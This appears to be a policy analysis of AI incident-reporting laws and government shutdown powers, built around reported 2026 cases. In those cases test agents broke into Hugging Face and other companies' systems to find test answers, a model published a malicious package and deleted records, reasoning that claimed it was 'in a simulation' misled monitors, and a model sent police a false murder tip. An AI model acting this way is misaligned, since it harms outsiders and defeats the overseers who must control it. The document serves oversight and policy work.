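An authority can use a shutdown plan only if someone tells it that a system has gone wrong. At first, usually only the developer or the deployer knows, and both have reasons to wait, because the facts are unclear and they may lose customers. Reporting laws therefore set out what a company must report, to whom and by when. OpenAI's and Anthropic's accounts of the 2026 break-ins by their models are detailed enough to show how the legal deadlines compare with what happened.

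### What a useful report contains

The official who reads a first report has to decide quickly whether anyone is still in danger and whom to call. If the hospital's scheduling agent has been cancelling appointments, the official needs to know:

- whether the agent is still running, and what it has queued
- the model's version, the agent's permissions, and who else uses the same version
- when the fault began, when someone noticed it, and when the company reported it
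- which patients lost appointments, and whether anyone has told them
- what the hospital or the developer has stopped, and who can stop the rest
- what nobody knows yet, and when the next update will come

Many incident report forms ask only for the date of the incident. If they also asked when the company noticed and reported it, regulators could tell whether the company was slow to notice or slow to report, which are faults that need different remedies.

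California requires a report to include only the date, the reasons the event qualifies as a "critical safety incident", a short and plain description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. An official could hardly act on so little information. The EU's Code of Practice calls for much more, including the start and end dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the company's response, an analysis of the causes and any related near misses. The first report may contain only what the company knows so far. The company then sends updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

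### Three reporting duties

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act (from January 1, 2027) | EU, AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | Harm from a catastrophic risk; tampering with or theft of weights, or loss of control, that causes death or injury; a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk | Nearly the same list | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law. The Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches |
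| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | Act: "without undue delay". Code: 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for the rest |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, the police or another suitable authority | New office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
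| Confidentiality | Exempt from the public records law; the office publishes an anonymised yearly summary | Largely as in California | The Act's confidentiality rules apply |

The deadlines start when the company learns of the incident or of its model's part in it, and none of these laws sets a deadline for noticing either. The laws apply to developers, so they would not require the hospital to report its own agent, although California also lets members of the public file reports. The Code's deadlines apply only to companies that signed it, including OpenAI and Anthropic, which both signed in 2025.

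California's definition counts loss of control of a model only if it causes death or bodily injury, so an agent could break into a dozen companies' systems without triggering that part of the law. The deception clause might apply, but it excludes tests designed to bring out the deception. In an order of September 18, the state therefore asked for recommendations, by November 16, on adding "a range of loss-of-control incidents" that would cover the recent ones.

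### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

According to the technical report by OpenAI, an internal team first saw agents using the internet without permission in late May. On June 27, a monitoring tool flagged activity inside the research network. Staff linked the activity to a cybersecurity test and advised that the test didn't need to stop. On July 5, after an internal service failed, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. They took the service offline, told the software's maker the next day and resumed cyber tests on July 7.

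By July 8 agents were on the internet again. Between July 11 and 13 they broke into part of Hugging Face's production systems, where they expected to find answers to their test, and downloaded four private code repositories. An internal research model did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. Both models ran without their usual cyber safeguards.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first and disclosed it on July 16 without knowing its source. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. OpenAI's next internal alert, on July 19, concerned activity in its own network. Responders began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later, three minutes after one of the agents had solved its assigned challenge. On July 20 they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and told Hugging Face. OpenAI disclosed the incident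 publicly on July 21. In an update a week later, OpenAI (2026) said the agents had also used accounts at four other services and that it was notifying the services' owners.

OpenAI blocked the test from running, cut the research systems' network access and locked down the research model's weights. On July 23 staff reported that they had shut down all work with that family of models, but on July 29 they found and shut down another version. This gives an authority good reason to ask for updates even after a company says it has stopped everything.

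The longer-term changes include severity levels that determine when staff must raise an alarm, and a clear decision on who may pause a system, notify victims and approve a restart. These changes directly address the June 27 decision. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports evidence from OpenAI's investigation that training may have inadvertently reinforced some of the behaviour, so faster alarms alone wouldn't remove the cause.

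### Anthropic's models in real companies

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company began searching for incidents on July 23, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. Anthropic stopped all cyber evaluations that day and identified three incidents the next day, the earliest from April. In each incident, a testing partner's environment was connected to the internet by mistake, although Claude had been told in its instructions that it had no access. The models then broke into the systems of three organisations.

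Anthropic notified its partner and tried to contact the three organisations on July 27. It reached two, and neither had noticed anything. In the incident that Anthropic later found most worrying, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran. The package stayed online for about an hour before the software registry's own security system removed it.

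The first account, from July, was incomplete. In August, while collecting records for METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident that its first search had missed. It dated from January and had gone unnoticed for about seven months. In September, Anthropic withdrew its earlier view that the incidents were mainly operational failures. It now thought that the models had disregarded evidence that their targets were real, and that its own claims about what Claude believed had been too strong. The new account also said that one model had deleted records, which the July account did not mention.

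Requiring a complete explanation within days would therefore have produced one that was confident but partly wrong. It is better to require the basic facts quickly and expect corrections. California allows amended reports but doesn't require them, which seems a mistake.

According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), detection took so long because the company had reviewed only a sample of records from most evaluations, and only afterwards. It has since added a monitor that blocks attempts to leave a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. Outside testers must now keep tests offline by default, check this before each test, state what the model may access and watch it in real time. Live monitoring matters because some of Anthropic's newer after-the-fact monitors would still have missed the Mythos 5 incident. They read the model's reasoning and were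 misled by its insistence that it was in a simulation.

Government testers can also cause incidents. On August 4 Britain's AISI reported that Mythos 5 had gone beyond its task in 9 of 43 test runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that the incident affected real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, which was its standard practice at the time but no longer is. An authority that runs its own tests should meet the same reporting duties it imposes on companies, and should report to someone outside its testing team.

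### A false tip to the police

On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 was carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen webpages when it sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder (Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026)). The police system marked the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28, 72 days after Claude sent it. The police learned of the incident on October 7 (October 8 by Anthropic's account) and called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

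Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, disclosed the tip along with other cases. In some, Claude ran commands on an outside server or reached data that was restricted or available only for a fee. Some of the websites involved belonged to federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic briefed the White House, notified each agency and described the real-world impact as minimal. It also turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

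The tip is hard to cover in a definition because Claude arguably broke no explicit limit. Its instructions ruled out logging in, entering personal data and buying things, but not submitting forms. A law that counts only broken instructions would miss this case and reward companies for writing vague instructions. California could instead count any case in which a system did something to an outsider that neither its operator nor the outsider had agreed to, which would include both the tip and the break-ins.

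### The European Commission asks questions

Both companies voluntarily gave documents to the EU's AI Office. The office judged these documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information (Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026, cited in Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said in October that the first requests had gone to the providers of the most advanced models. The requests covered security, including whether models run in environments they can't break out of, as well as external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models.

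Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, adds that the Commission wanted to know whether the break-ins had affected any organisations in the EU. On December 4 Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or slip to January. The Commission said only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. As of December 6, it had not announced a formal investigation or found a violation.

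Both incidents happened during tests, and the AI Act exempts work done before a model goes on the market. An investigation would therefore have to settle whether the Act covers them. Some lawyers conclude that it does not. Their argument is strongest for the Hugging Face break-in, because the research model that carried out most of it was never meant for release.

The Commission could reply that Article 55 of the Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to assess and reduce risks that may come from developing a model, as well as from selling and using it. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission could also reply that the exemption doesn't cover testing "in real world conditions". The companies could answer that this phrase means a planned trial outside the laboratory, and that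 nobody planned for these models to reach real companies.

The reply based on Article 55 looks better, at least for models that a company sells. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 are all commercial models, but the Commission would still have to establish whether each was on the market when the tests took place. Anthropic describes its tests as ones it regularly runs before release. The companies may also point out that the events predate August 2, when the Commission's enforcement powers began. Research is exempt because its effects normally stay in the laboratory, but the effects of these tests did not. If the exemption covers them anyway, Europe's reporting duty does not apply to the worst known incidents.

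### Would the deadlines have helped?

OpenAI told the public the day after it linked its agents to Hugging Face, sooner than any of the laws in the table would have required. But the break-in had ended a week before. Whether a report could have come in time depends on which event starts the clock:

| Clock starts | 72 hours | 5 days | 15 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 27, alert about agents in the research network | June 30 | July 2 | July 12 |
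| July 5, discovery that agents controlled an internal service | July 8 | July 10 | July 20 |
| July 20, link to Hugging Face | July 23 | July 25 | August 4 |

The agents were inside Hugging Face's systems from July 11 to 13. If the July 5 discovery had counted as an incident, a report would have arrived before the break-in under New York's deadline or the Code's deadline for cybersecurity breaches, but a week too late under California's. If only the July 20 discovery counts, a report would have arrived too late under any of these deadlines. New York's shorter deadline is an improvement, but its law shares most of California's narrow definition of an incident, which matters more here than the deadline.

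An early report would have helped only if someone at the authority had read it and asked why OpenAI had already resumed the tests. It could also have helped identify the attacker. According to OpenAI, Hugging Face's investigators had found the address of an OpenAI server in their evidence. An authority that had both companies' reports on July 16 might have connected them that day instead of four days later.

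For the other incidents, most of the delay came before anyone noticed.

| Incident | Until the developer noticed | Until the developer told those affected |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 9 days from the start of the break-in | Same day |
| Anthropic's first three incidents | About three months for the earliest | 3 days, for the two organisations it reached |
| False police tip | 72 days | 9 or 10 days |

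The police waited at least 81 days in all. A 24-hour reporting deadline would have cut that to 73. If Anthropic had instead searched all its records every month and taken 15 days to report what it found, the wait would have been at most about 46 days. With a daily search and the same reporting time, it would have been at most 16. A deadline that starts at discovery also gives a company a reason not to look, so a reporting law should specify how often developers must search their logs and how much of the logs each search must cover.

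Some incidents happen too fast for a report to an authority to help. The malicious package did its damage in about an hour, so even a report filed within a 24-hour deadline would have reached officials long after the registry had removed the package. In such cases, the victims and the services involved need to be notified first.

### Too many reports

The usual objection to a wide definition is that companies will report everything to protect themselves and officials will miss the serious cases. Anthropic's second search, which covered about 481 million transcripts, shows how many reports there could be. A first scan picked out 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access. A second scan, by Claude, found the four known incidents and no others of similar severity. If the law had required a report for each of the 9.2 million, an official spending one minute on each would have needed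 about 77 years of full-time work to read them.

Nobody proposes a duty that broad, but the objection is still serious for the AI Office's small evaluation unit. Requiring different reports for different events would address it. A company would report at once if a system affected an outsider without permission or took control of something inside the company that it was not supposed to control. It would list lesser events, such as blocked attempts to leave a test environment, in a short table every three months.

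Officials can check the table by sampling. Suppose a company lists 2,000 events as minor, but 20 of them were serious. Reading 200 at random gives officials nearly a 90% chance of finding at least one of the 20, and one is enough to justify a closer look at the rest.

This division would delay some early warnings. OpenAI's discovery of July 5 would have required an immediate report, but the alert of June 27 would probably have gone into the quarterly table. A rule broad enough to require immediate reports of every early signal would also require them for many harmless events. But the quarterly lists would let an authority learn which kinds of minor event tend to come before serious ones, and then require immediate reports of those too.

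Companies also worry that a firm that searches hard for incidents and reports them honestly will seem more dangerous than one that doesn't search. Anthropic's incidents became public because it searched for them. An authority can reduce this problem by publishing how much each company searched alongside how much it found, and by penalizing only companies that concealed incidents or failed to search.

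### An emergency procedure

The authority needs a procedure for serious reports that a tired official can follow at night. The times below are suggestions for a case like the hospital's, in which an agent may be misbehaving at several sites. Each authority should adjust them after a drill.

| Step | What the official does | Finish within |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm | Calls the company back on a number already on file and asks for the log entries that show what the system did | 15 minutes |
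| Classify | Asks whether the harm is continuing, whether it can spread, and whether anyone can undo it | 30 minutes |
| Notify | Makes sure that the people affected, and other users of the same version, get a warning | 1 hour |
| Contain | Agrees with the company on the narrowest measure that will work, and on what to do if it fails | 1 hour |
| Preserve evidence | Tells every party to stop automatic deletion and save the logs, the model version and the agent's instructions | 2 hours |
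| Inform other countries | Sends a short notice to foreign counterparts | Same day |

The steps overlap. A pause that is easy to reverse shouldn't wait until a report is confirmed, but more drastic measures should, because otherwise a company could easily get a competitor's system switched off by filing a false report.

Classification should depend on what the system did, not on how familiar the setting is. On June 27 OpenAI's staff traced the strange activity to a test and let the test continue. Answering the three questions in the table might have led them to a different decision, because the activity was continuing, many agents were taking part, and nobody had established how far it could spread. If the official can't answer one of the questions, the case should go into the higher class until someone can.

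Victims should be warned even if the incident is not yet fully explained. Hugging Face could act on a list of stolen credentials without knowing why an AI model had taken them. A useful warning to the hospitals would give the model's version and tell staff to block the agent's account and check the night's cancellations. If the developer refuses to contain a fault that affects many hospitals, the authority needs the legal power to order a shutdown.

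Evidence disappears quickly, partly because repairs destroy it. OpenAI preserved the storage of its compromised service before rebuilding the service, and investigators should expect every company to do the same. Anthropic found its January incident in August only because it still had the test logs, which would have been lost if the company had deleted such logs after 90 days. A year seems a reasonable minimum for keeping the logs of agents that can act on outside systems.

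Informing other countries is the step authorities are most likely to postpone, because the facts are incomplete and some are secret. In October, the EU was still asking whether the summer's break-ins had affected European organisations. A notice in July could have let those organisations check for themselves. Such a notice needs only the model and version, the dates, the traces a victim might find in its logs, and a phone number that someone will answer.

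## Legal power to order a shutdown

OpenAI and Anthropic stopped their own tests in July 2026 once they understood what their models had done, without a government order. An authority needs the legal power to order a shutdown for when a company disputes the facts, asks for more time or refuses. Of the Western laws written for AI and now in force, only the EU's AI Act lets officials take a general-purpose model off the market. Lawmakers in California and Congress are considering powers that would work faster.

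Lawmakers drafting a shutdown power must decide who can give the order, what evidence they need, and which systems it can cover. They must also decide how much has to stop and for how long, what a court can review, and who bears the loss.

| Law or proposal | Who decides | Evidence | Systems | How much stops | How long | Court review | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California (vetoed in 2024) | Developer, or a court if the state sued | Conditions the developer wrote in advance | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million | Training, the model and modified versions the developer controls | No limit | Before any court order | Developer and customers |
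| AI Act, Article 14 (from December 2027) | Deployer's staff | Their own judgement | High-risk uses | One system | Until staff restart it | Not needed | Deployer |
| AI Act, Article 93 (enforceable since August 2026) | European Commission | "Necessary and appropriate" | General-purpose models | Supply in the EU, or copies already supplied | No limit | Afterwards | Provider and customers |
| AI Kill Switch Act (introduced, not passed) | US Secretary of Homeland Security | A listed incident "has occurred" | Computing cost over $100 million; revenue from the system of at least $500 million | Anything from one account to the whole system | No limit | Afterwards | Company and customers |
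| California's November report (recommendations) | The state | An emergency | Dangerous models | The model; also caps on self-improving AI | For legislators to settle | For legislators to settle | For legislators to settle |
| Sanders-Casar bill (introduced, not passed) | Congress, in advance | Traits listed in the bill | Superintelligent AI and its "precursors" | Development as well as use | Permanent ban, temporary pause | Ordinary courts | Developers |

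SB 1047 and Article 14 require that AI systems can be shut down, but they don't give any official the power to order a shutdown. The requirement is easier to defend without that power, because a company can hardly object to being able to stop its own product but may have good reasons to fear an order from a politician.

### California's first attempt

SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in 2024, required a developer to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown" before it began training a covered model. A full shutdown meant stopping the training, the model and every modified version, but only as far as the developer controlled them, so it didn't cover copies that others had downloaded. The developer also had to describe in advance the conditions under which it would shut the model down, and consider whether doing so could disrupt critical infrastructure. The bill also required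 companies that rented out large computing clusters to be able to cut off a customer's models.

No official could have ordered a shutdown directly. The state's attorney general could have sued over a violation and asked for an injunction, which takes longer than an emergency order but needs a judge's approval.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In his veto message, he argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill took no account of whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. Both objections concern which systems the bill covered rather than shutdown itself, which made it easier for Newsom to return to the idea in an order two years later. The order revived parts of the vetoed bill, according to *Newsom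 orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026).

### What the EU can already do

Article 14 of the AI Act covers high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants or deciding which emergency patients to treat first. The developer must build the system so that the people overseeing it can bring it to a halt in a safe state, using a "stop" button or a similar procedure. In a hospital, the safe state matters as much as the button, because a triage system that goes blank may do more harm than one that makes mistakes. An agent that only reschedules outpatient appointments is probably not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the hospital would have to ask for a stop function in its contract.

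The EU has passed an amendment postponing these duties, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). They now apply from December 2, 2027 for the uses the Act lists, and from August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

Article 93 of the EU AI Act gives the European Commission its power over the models themselves. Where "necessary and appropriate", the Commission may request that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that ignores a request risks a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. The Act defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems, and the same definitions presumably apply to models. Withdrawal stops further supply, while recall also aims to disable the copies deployers already have. Neither would do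 much about an open-weight model that thousands of people have downloaded.

Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the Commission can demand that a provider reduce a risk only after evaluating the model and finding a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk. The article sets no such condition for taking the model off the market, although that is the harsher measure. EU law generally requires measures to be proportionate, so a court would probably expect similar evidence anyway.

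The Commission must normally give a provider at least ten working days to comment before it acts, but it can skip this step in urgent cases. The provider can challenge the measure in the EU's courts within two months, and the measure stays in force unless the court suspends it. By early December 2026, the Commission had not announced any measure under Article 93. The first measure will probably follow months of questions and dialogue, a process much better suited to a model with weak safeguards than to an agent that is already breaking into other companies' systems.

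### The AI Kill Switch Act

The AI Kill Switch Act deals more directly with emergencies than any other American bill. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it in the House on July 23, 2026. It would require covered companies to be able to stop a system from answering, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, would write the detailed rules within 90 days of the bill becoming law.

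The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers systems whose training used computing power worth more than $100 million at American cloud prices. If a chip doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second costs $2 an hour, $100 million buys 50 million chip-hours, or about 7 × 10^25 operations, which is between the EU's upper threshold and California's. If the price halves, the threshold measured in operations doubles. CISA would have to update the definition every year, which should prevent the threshold from drifting far.

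The company must also offer the system to others through a hosted service or something similar, and earn at least $500 million a year from it. This excludes a developer that uses a dangerous model only internally, or one that publishes the weights and runs no service. A large cloud company that resells the model could be covered.

The secretary of homeland security could give an order after finding that a "covered incident" had occurred, and would first have to consult the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence. Neither would have to agree. The bill lists four kinds of incident:

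- a system interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down
- a system does something its developer or operator did not intend, causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage
- a system hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

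Only one of the four requires harm. The examples of loss of control include disobeying instructions in a setting related to critical infrastructure. If the hospital's scheduling agent ran on a covered model, its cancellations could qualify as loss of control, and the secretary could lawfully order action against that model. The main protection against an overly broad response is a requirement that the action be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident.

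In other ways, the trigger is narrow. Under the bill's text, an incident must already have happened, so proof that a model could help design a weapon would not be enough by itself. The sponsors' announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), describes the power more broadly, as covering systems that "can cause catastrophic harm".

The bill also excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* reports that lawmakers cited OpenAI's escaped test agents as evidence that voluntary commitments are not enough. Yet those agents were taking part in a test, so the exclusion might cover that incident. The department could answer that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in "a controlled environment", and that an environment is not controlled if agents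 reach Hugging Face from it. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", and OpenAI would surely rely on that phrase. The sponsors could fix this by adding a sentence that limits the exclusion to tests that affect nobody outside the test.

### What happens after an order

A company that receives an order would have to carry it out as soon as practicable, preserve the model's weights and usage records, warn operators and users, and confirm that it had complied. The department would then check compliance by inspecting the site or the records. It would also report to Congress, though the bill sets no deadline.

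The company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary, who issued the order, to reconsider. If the secretary did not answer within five days, the request would count as refused. The company could also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. The order would stay in force during the secretary's review, and during the court case unless the company persuaded the court to suspend it.

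Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) lists maximum penalties of $2 million a day for lacking the required switch and $20 million a day for disobeying an order. A developer with $50 billion in yearly revenue takes in about $137 million a day. If most of that came from one model, paying the fine would be cheaper than complying. The department would also have to give notice and an opportunity for a hearing before imposing a fine. The attorney general could ask a court to enforce the order, which is a more serious threat because executives who defy a court can be punished for contempt.

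Lieu argued in August that Congress needed to pass the bill in 2026 (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026)). It had not done so by early December. If the bill doesn't pass before Congress's term ends in early January, it will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. In its client alert *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale expects congressional oversight to increase in the coming year, which might help.

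### California's second attempt

In Executive Order N-9-26 of September 18, California Governor Newsom asked the Government Operations Agency to assess possible changes to state law, including a "kill switch" for frontier models, with a certified verifier who would regularly check that it works. The order itself did not create a power to shut models down.

The agency responded in November with *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. It had consulted the state's Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts, including Gillian Hadfield, who works on legal systems for AI, and Alondra Nelson, a former head of the White House science office. According to the Governor of California's summary, the state would write baseline standards instead of the companies. Companies would need independently verified procedures for containing and shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate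 shutdown in an emergency. Verifying the procedures in advance is better than checking a shutdown after ordering it, as the department does under the Kill Switch Act, because a verifier would find a faulty shutdown procedure before anyone needed it.

The report also recommends a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. Such a cap is harder to enforce than a shutdown, because a model that improves its successor inside a company's data centre may leave no sign outside, whereas an attack on a hospital has victims who complain. The state would have to limit something it can measure, such as the computing power that models can use for experiments no person has approved, and it would need inspectors or verifiers to read the logs.

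Supporters describe the cap differently. In Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026), Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI praises the report for including a ban on recursive self-improvement. The governor's office describes a power to impose a cap, and the state might never use that power. Legislators will have to choose between a ban and a discretionary power, which would have very different effects on a company planning its research.

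Lawmakers will also have to define an emergency. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* (November 2026) criticises official summaries for giving a standard of judgement without saying what evidence would meet it. Bullock, however, found detailed guidance on emergency shutdown in the report. That guidance isn't legally binding, so the criticism will be fair if a bill repeats the word "emergency" without including the guidance.

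Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work on legislation from January 2027. An ordinary California law passed in 2027 would take effect on January 1, 2028, unless two-thirds of each house agreed to treat it as urgent. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on auditing AI companies, has urged Newsom to call a special session or use existing powers instead. Until one of these happens, California has no power of its own to order an AI model shut down in an emergency.

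### Other bills in Congress

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of another federal bill, the SAFE AI Act, a day after California's report (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). According to Bureau of AI, the bill would let the government stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". Unlike the Kill Switch Act's trigger, that standard could be met before anyone had been hurt.

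The FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte introduced in July, also contains an emergency authority. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post on the bill, says this authority depends on "catastrophic risk", such as a risk of 50 or more deaths or serious injuries. Anthropic has reportedly given lawmakers a draft that would likewise limit government action to imminent, catastrophic risks. Critics quoted in Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) object that this lets technology companies decide how many deaths are acceptable. The objection is a little unfair, because any numerical trigger implies an acceptable number of deaths, whoever drafts it, and the Kill Switch Act sets its own figure at 10. But a high threshold makes it easier for a company to argue that an official acted too soon.

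Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want Congress to decide in advance which AI systems to prohibit, rather than leave the decision to officials in an emergency. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September 2026, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Supporters can argue that an emergency order comes only after someone has built the dangerous system. But a wrong definition in the law would be more serious than a mistaken order, because Congress would have to pass another law to correct it, while an official can withdraw an order by the next morning. Reason, a libertarian magazine, argues in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (November 2026) that the bill would cover systems already in use.

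Congress has not passed any of these three proposals. Casar has since called a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement, a priority for the next Congress, which suggests the full bill is unlikely to pass.

### Who may stop what, and when?

Klaassen and Frazier (2026) make the most direct criticism of these plans in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, published by the legal site Lawfare. They argue that it remains dangerously unclear who would order a shutdown, what it would shut off and when it would be justified. They also acknowledge the political pressure, citing a poll in which half of American adults wanted AI development paused.

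The complaint about the decision-maker fits the United States as a whole fairly well, though not the Kill Switch Act alone, since the bill names one. If Congress and California adopted all the proposals, a company could receive orders from Homeland Security, a new AI department and the California government, while the Commerce Department kept the export controls it used in June 2026. None of the proposals specifies what a company should do if one agency orders it to stop a model that the Pentagon needs running.

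The criticism is stronger on the question of what must be shut down. SB 1047 defined a full shutdown, but the Kill Switch Act uses "shut down" without defining it. A company might believe it had complied after disabling the public service, even if its staff still used the model or an almost identical version stayed online under another name. CISA's rules could settle this, and they should also cover queued actions and agents' accounts, which can remain active after the model is shut down.

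The trigger is vague mainly at the lower end. Whether a system has a "goal" that nobody intended is a matter of interpretation, unlike a count of ten deaths, and researchers disagree about whether today's models have goals at all. Conduct would be easier to prove. For example, the trigger could include any case in which a system entered a computer without permission and continued after its operator tried to stop it.

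Supporters of the bill answer that the present situation is worse. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, quoted by Roll Call, points out that no law guarantees that companies can shut down their most powerful systems. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation calls the bill a "commonsense safeguard". Both remarks are good arguments for requiring a shutdown switch, but weaker ones for this particular emergency power. The best argument for the power is that agency rules can be precise about things that Congress would get wrong or fail to update. The bill also calls for CISA to consider milder measures first, such as slowing a system down or moving customers to an earlier version.

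The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* makes a different argument against the idea. It opens with a scenario in which an AI system has disabled air traffic control and locked its operators out of the servers. A legal order would add little there, because the company is already trying to stop the system and can't. But the scenario is a reason to require tested switches that the system can't reach, which is the less controversial half of the bill.

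### Abuse, speech and a fair hearing

A government that can shut down a company's main product can also threaten to do so for reasons other than safety. This risk is plausible in the United States, where a federal judge has found that the Pentagon illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism. Under the Kill Switch Act, a single cabinet member would determine the facts, choose the measure and rule on the first appeal.

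The bill's sponsors can reply that the government already holds such power, with fewer rules. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises the law professor Alan Rozenshtein's argument that Washington has enormous power over frontier AI and no coherent standard for using it. Lieu presents the bill as a source of "clear authority and process". A statute with a list of incidents, a report to Congress and a named court would improve on improvised orders if the government had to use it. But the bill does not make its process exclusive. An official who found its conditions inconvenient could still use export controls, so the new safeguards would bind only officials who chose to follow them. A clause making the process exclusive, at least for domestic safety emergencies, would answer much of the objection.

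A shutdown order raises a free-speech problem because people use AI systems to read, write and publish. American courts are very suspicious of orders that stop speech before it happens, and a federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects computer source code. Courts have not settled whether it also protects a model's answers. An order aimed at a system's actions, such as breaking into a network, should be much easier to defend than one aimed at its answers.

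The Kill Switch Act also requires a company to be able to suspend any account or user that the secretary identifies as posing a risk of a covered incident, or of breaking the law or the terms of service. An order issued after an incident may include such suspensions. Terms of service often forbid legal conduct, so the secretary could end up enforcing a company's own rules against a journalist or a political group. Limiting this provision to accounts connected with the incident would not take away any power the government needs in an emergency.

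Companies also object to having to obey a shutdown order before anyone hears their side. American law allows this if the danger is real and a hearing follows promptly. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let inspectors stop a mine at once if it threatened public safety. Mine owners could ask for temporary relief and get an answer within five days, the same period as in the Kill Switch Act. Unlike the AI bill, however, the mining law made an order expire after 30 days unless the government held a public hearing. A court could still uphold the AI bill, but the bill would be easier to defend if the secretary's failure to respond lifted the order instead of confirming it.

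### How long, and at whose expense

The missing time limit matters more if the law allows orders before harm occurs. Suppose a fault would cause $10 billion in damage, and shutting the model down for a week costs its developer and customers $400 million. The shutdown is worth ordering if it prevents a chance of damage above

$400 million / $10 billion = 4%

If the law required officials to wait for an incident, they could not order a shutdown even when the chance of harm was 50%. If they ordered one whenever the chance reached 4%, 24 of every 25 orders would stop a model that would not have caused harm. A power to act before harm occurs can therefore be justified even if most orders turn out to be mistaken, but those mistakes are tolerable only if the orders end quickly.

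An American judge who issues a restraining order without hearing the other side can normally make it last no more than 14 days, with one extension. An AI law could similarly let an official stop a system for three days on written findings and require a judge's approval for anything longer. Three days would be enough to check the logs in many cases. Officials would have more reason to check them than under an open-ended order, because they would have to show the judge what they had found.

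None of the texts compared here provides for compensation. Suppose $70 million of the $400 million loss is the developer's lost sales and $330 million is its customers' lost work. A fund that compensated only the developer would cover less than a fifth of the loss, although the customers had no part in the fault. Most customers would have to rely on their contracts, which often excuse a supplier that is obeying a government order.

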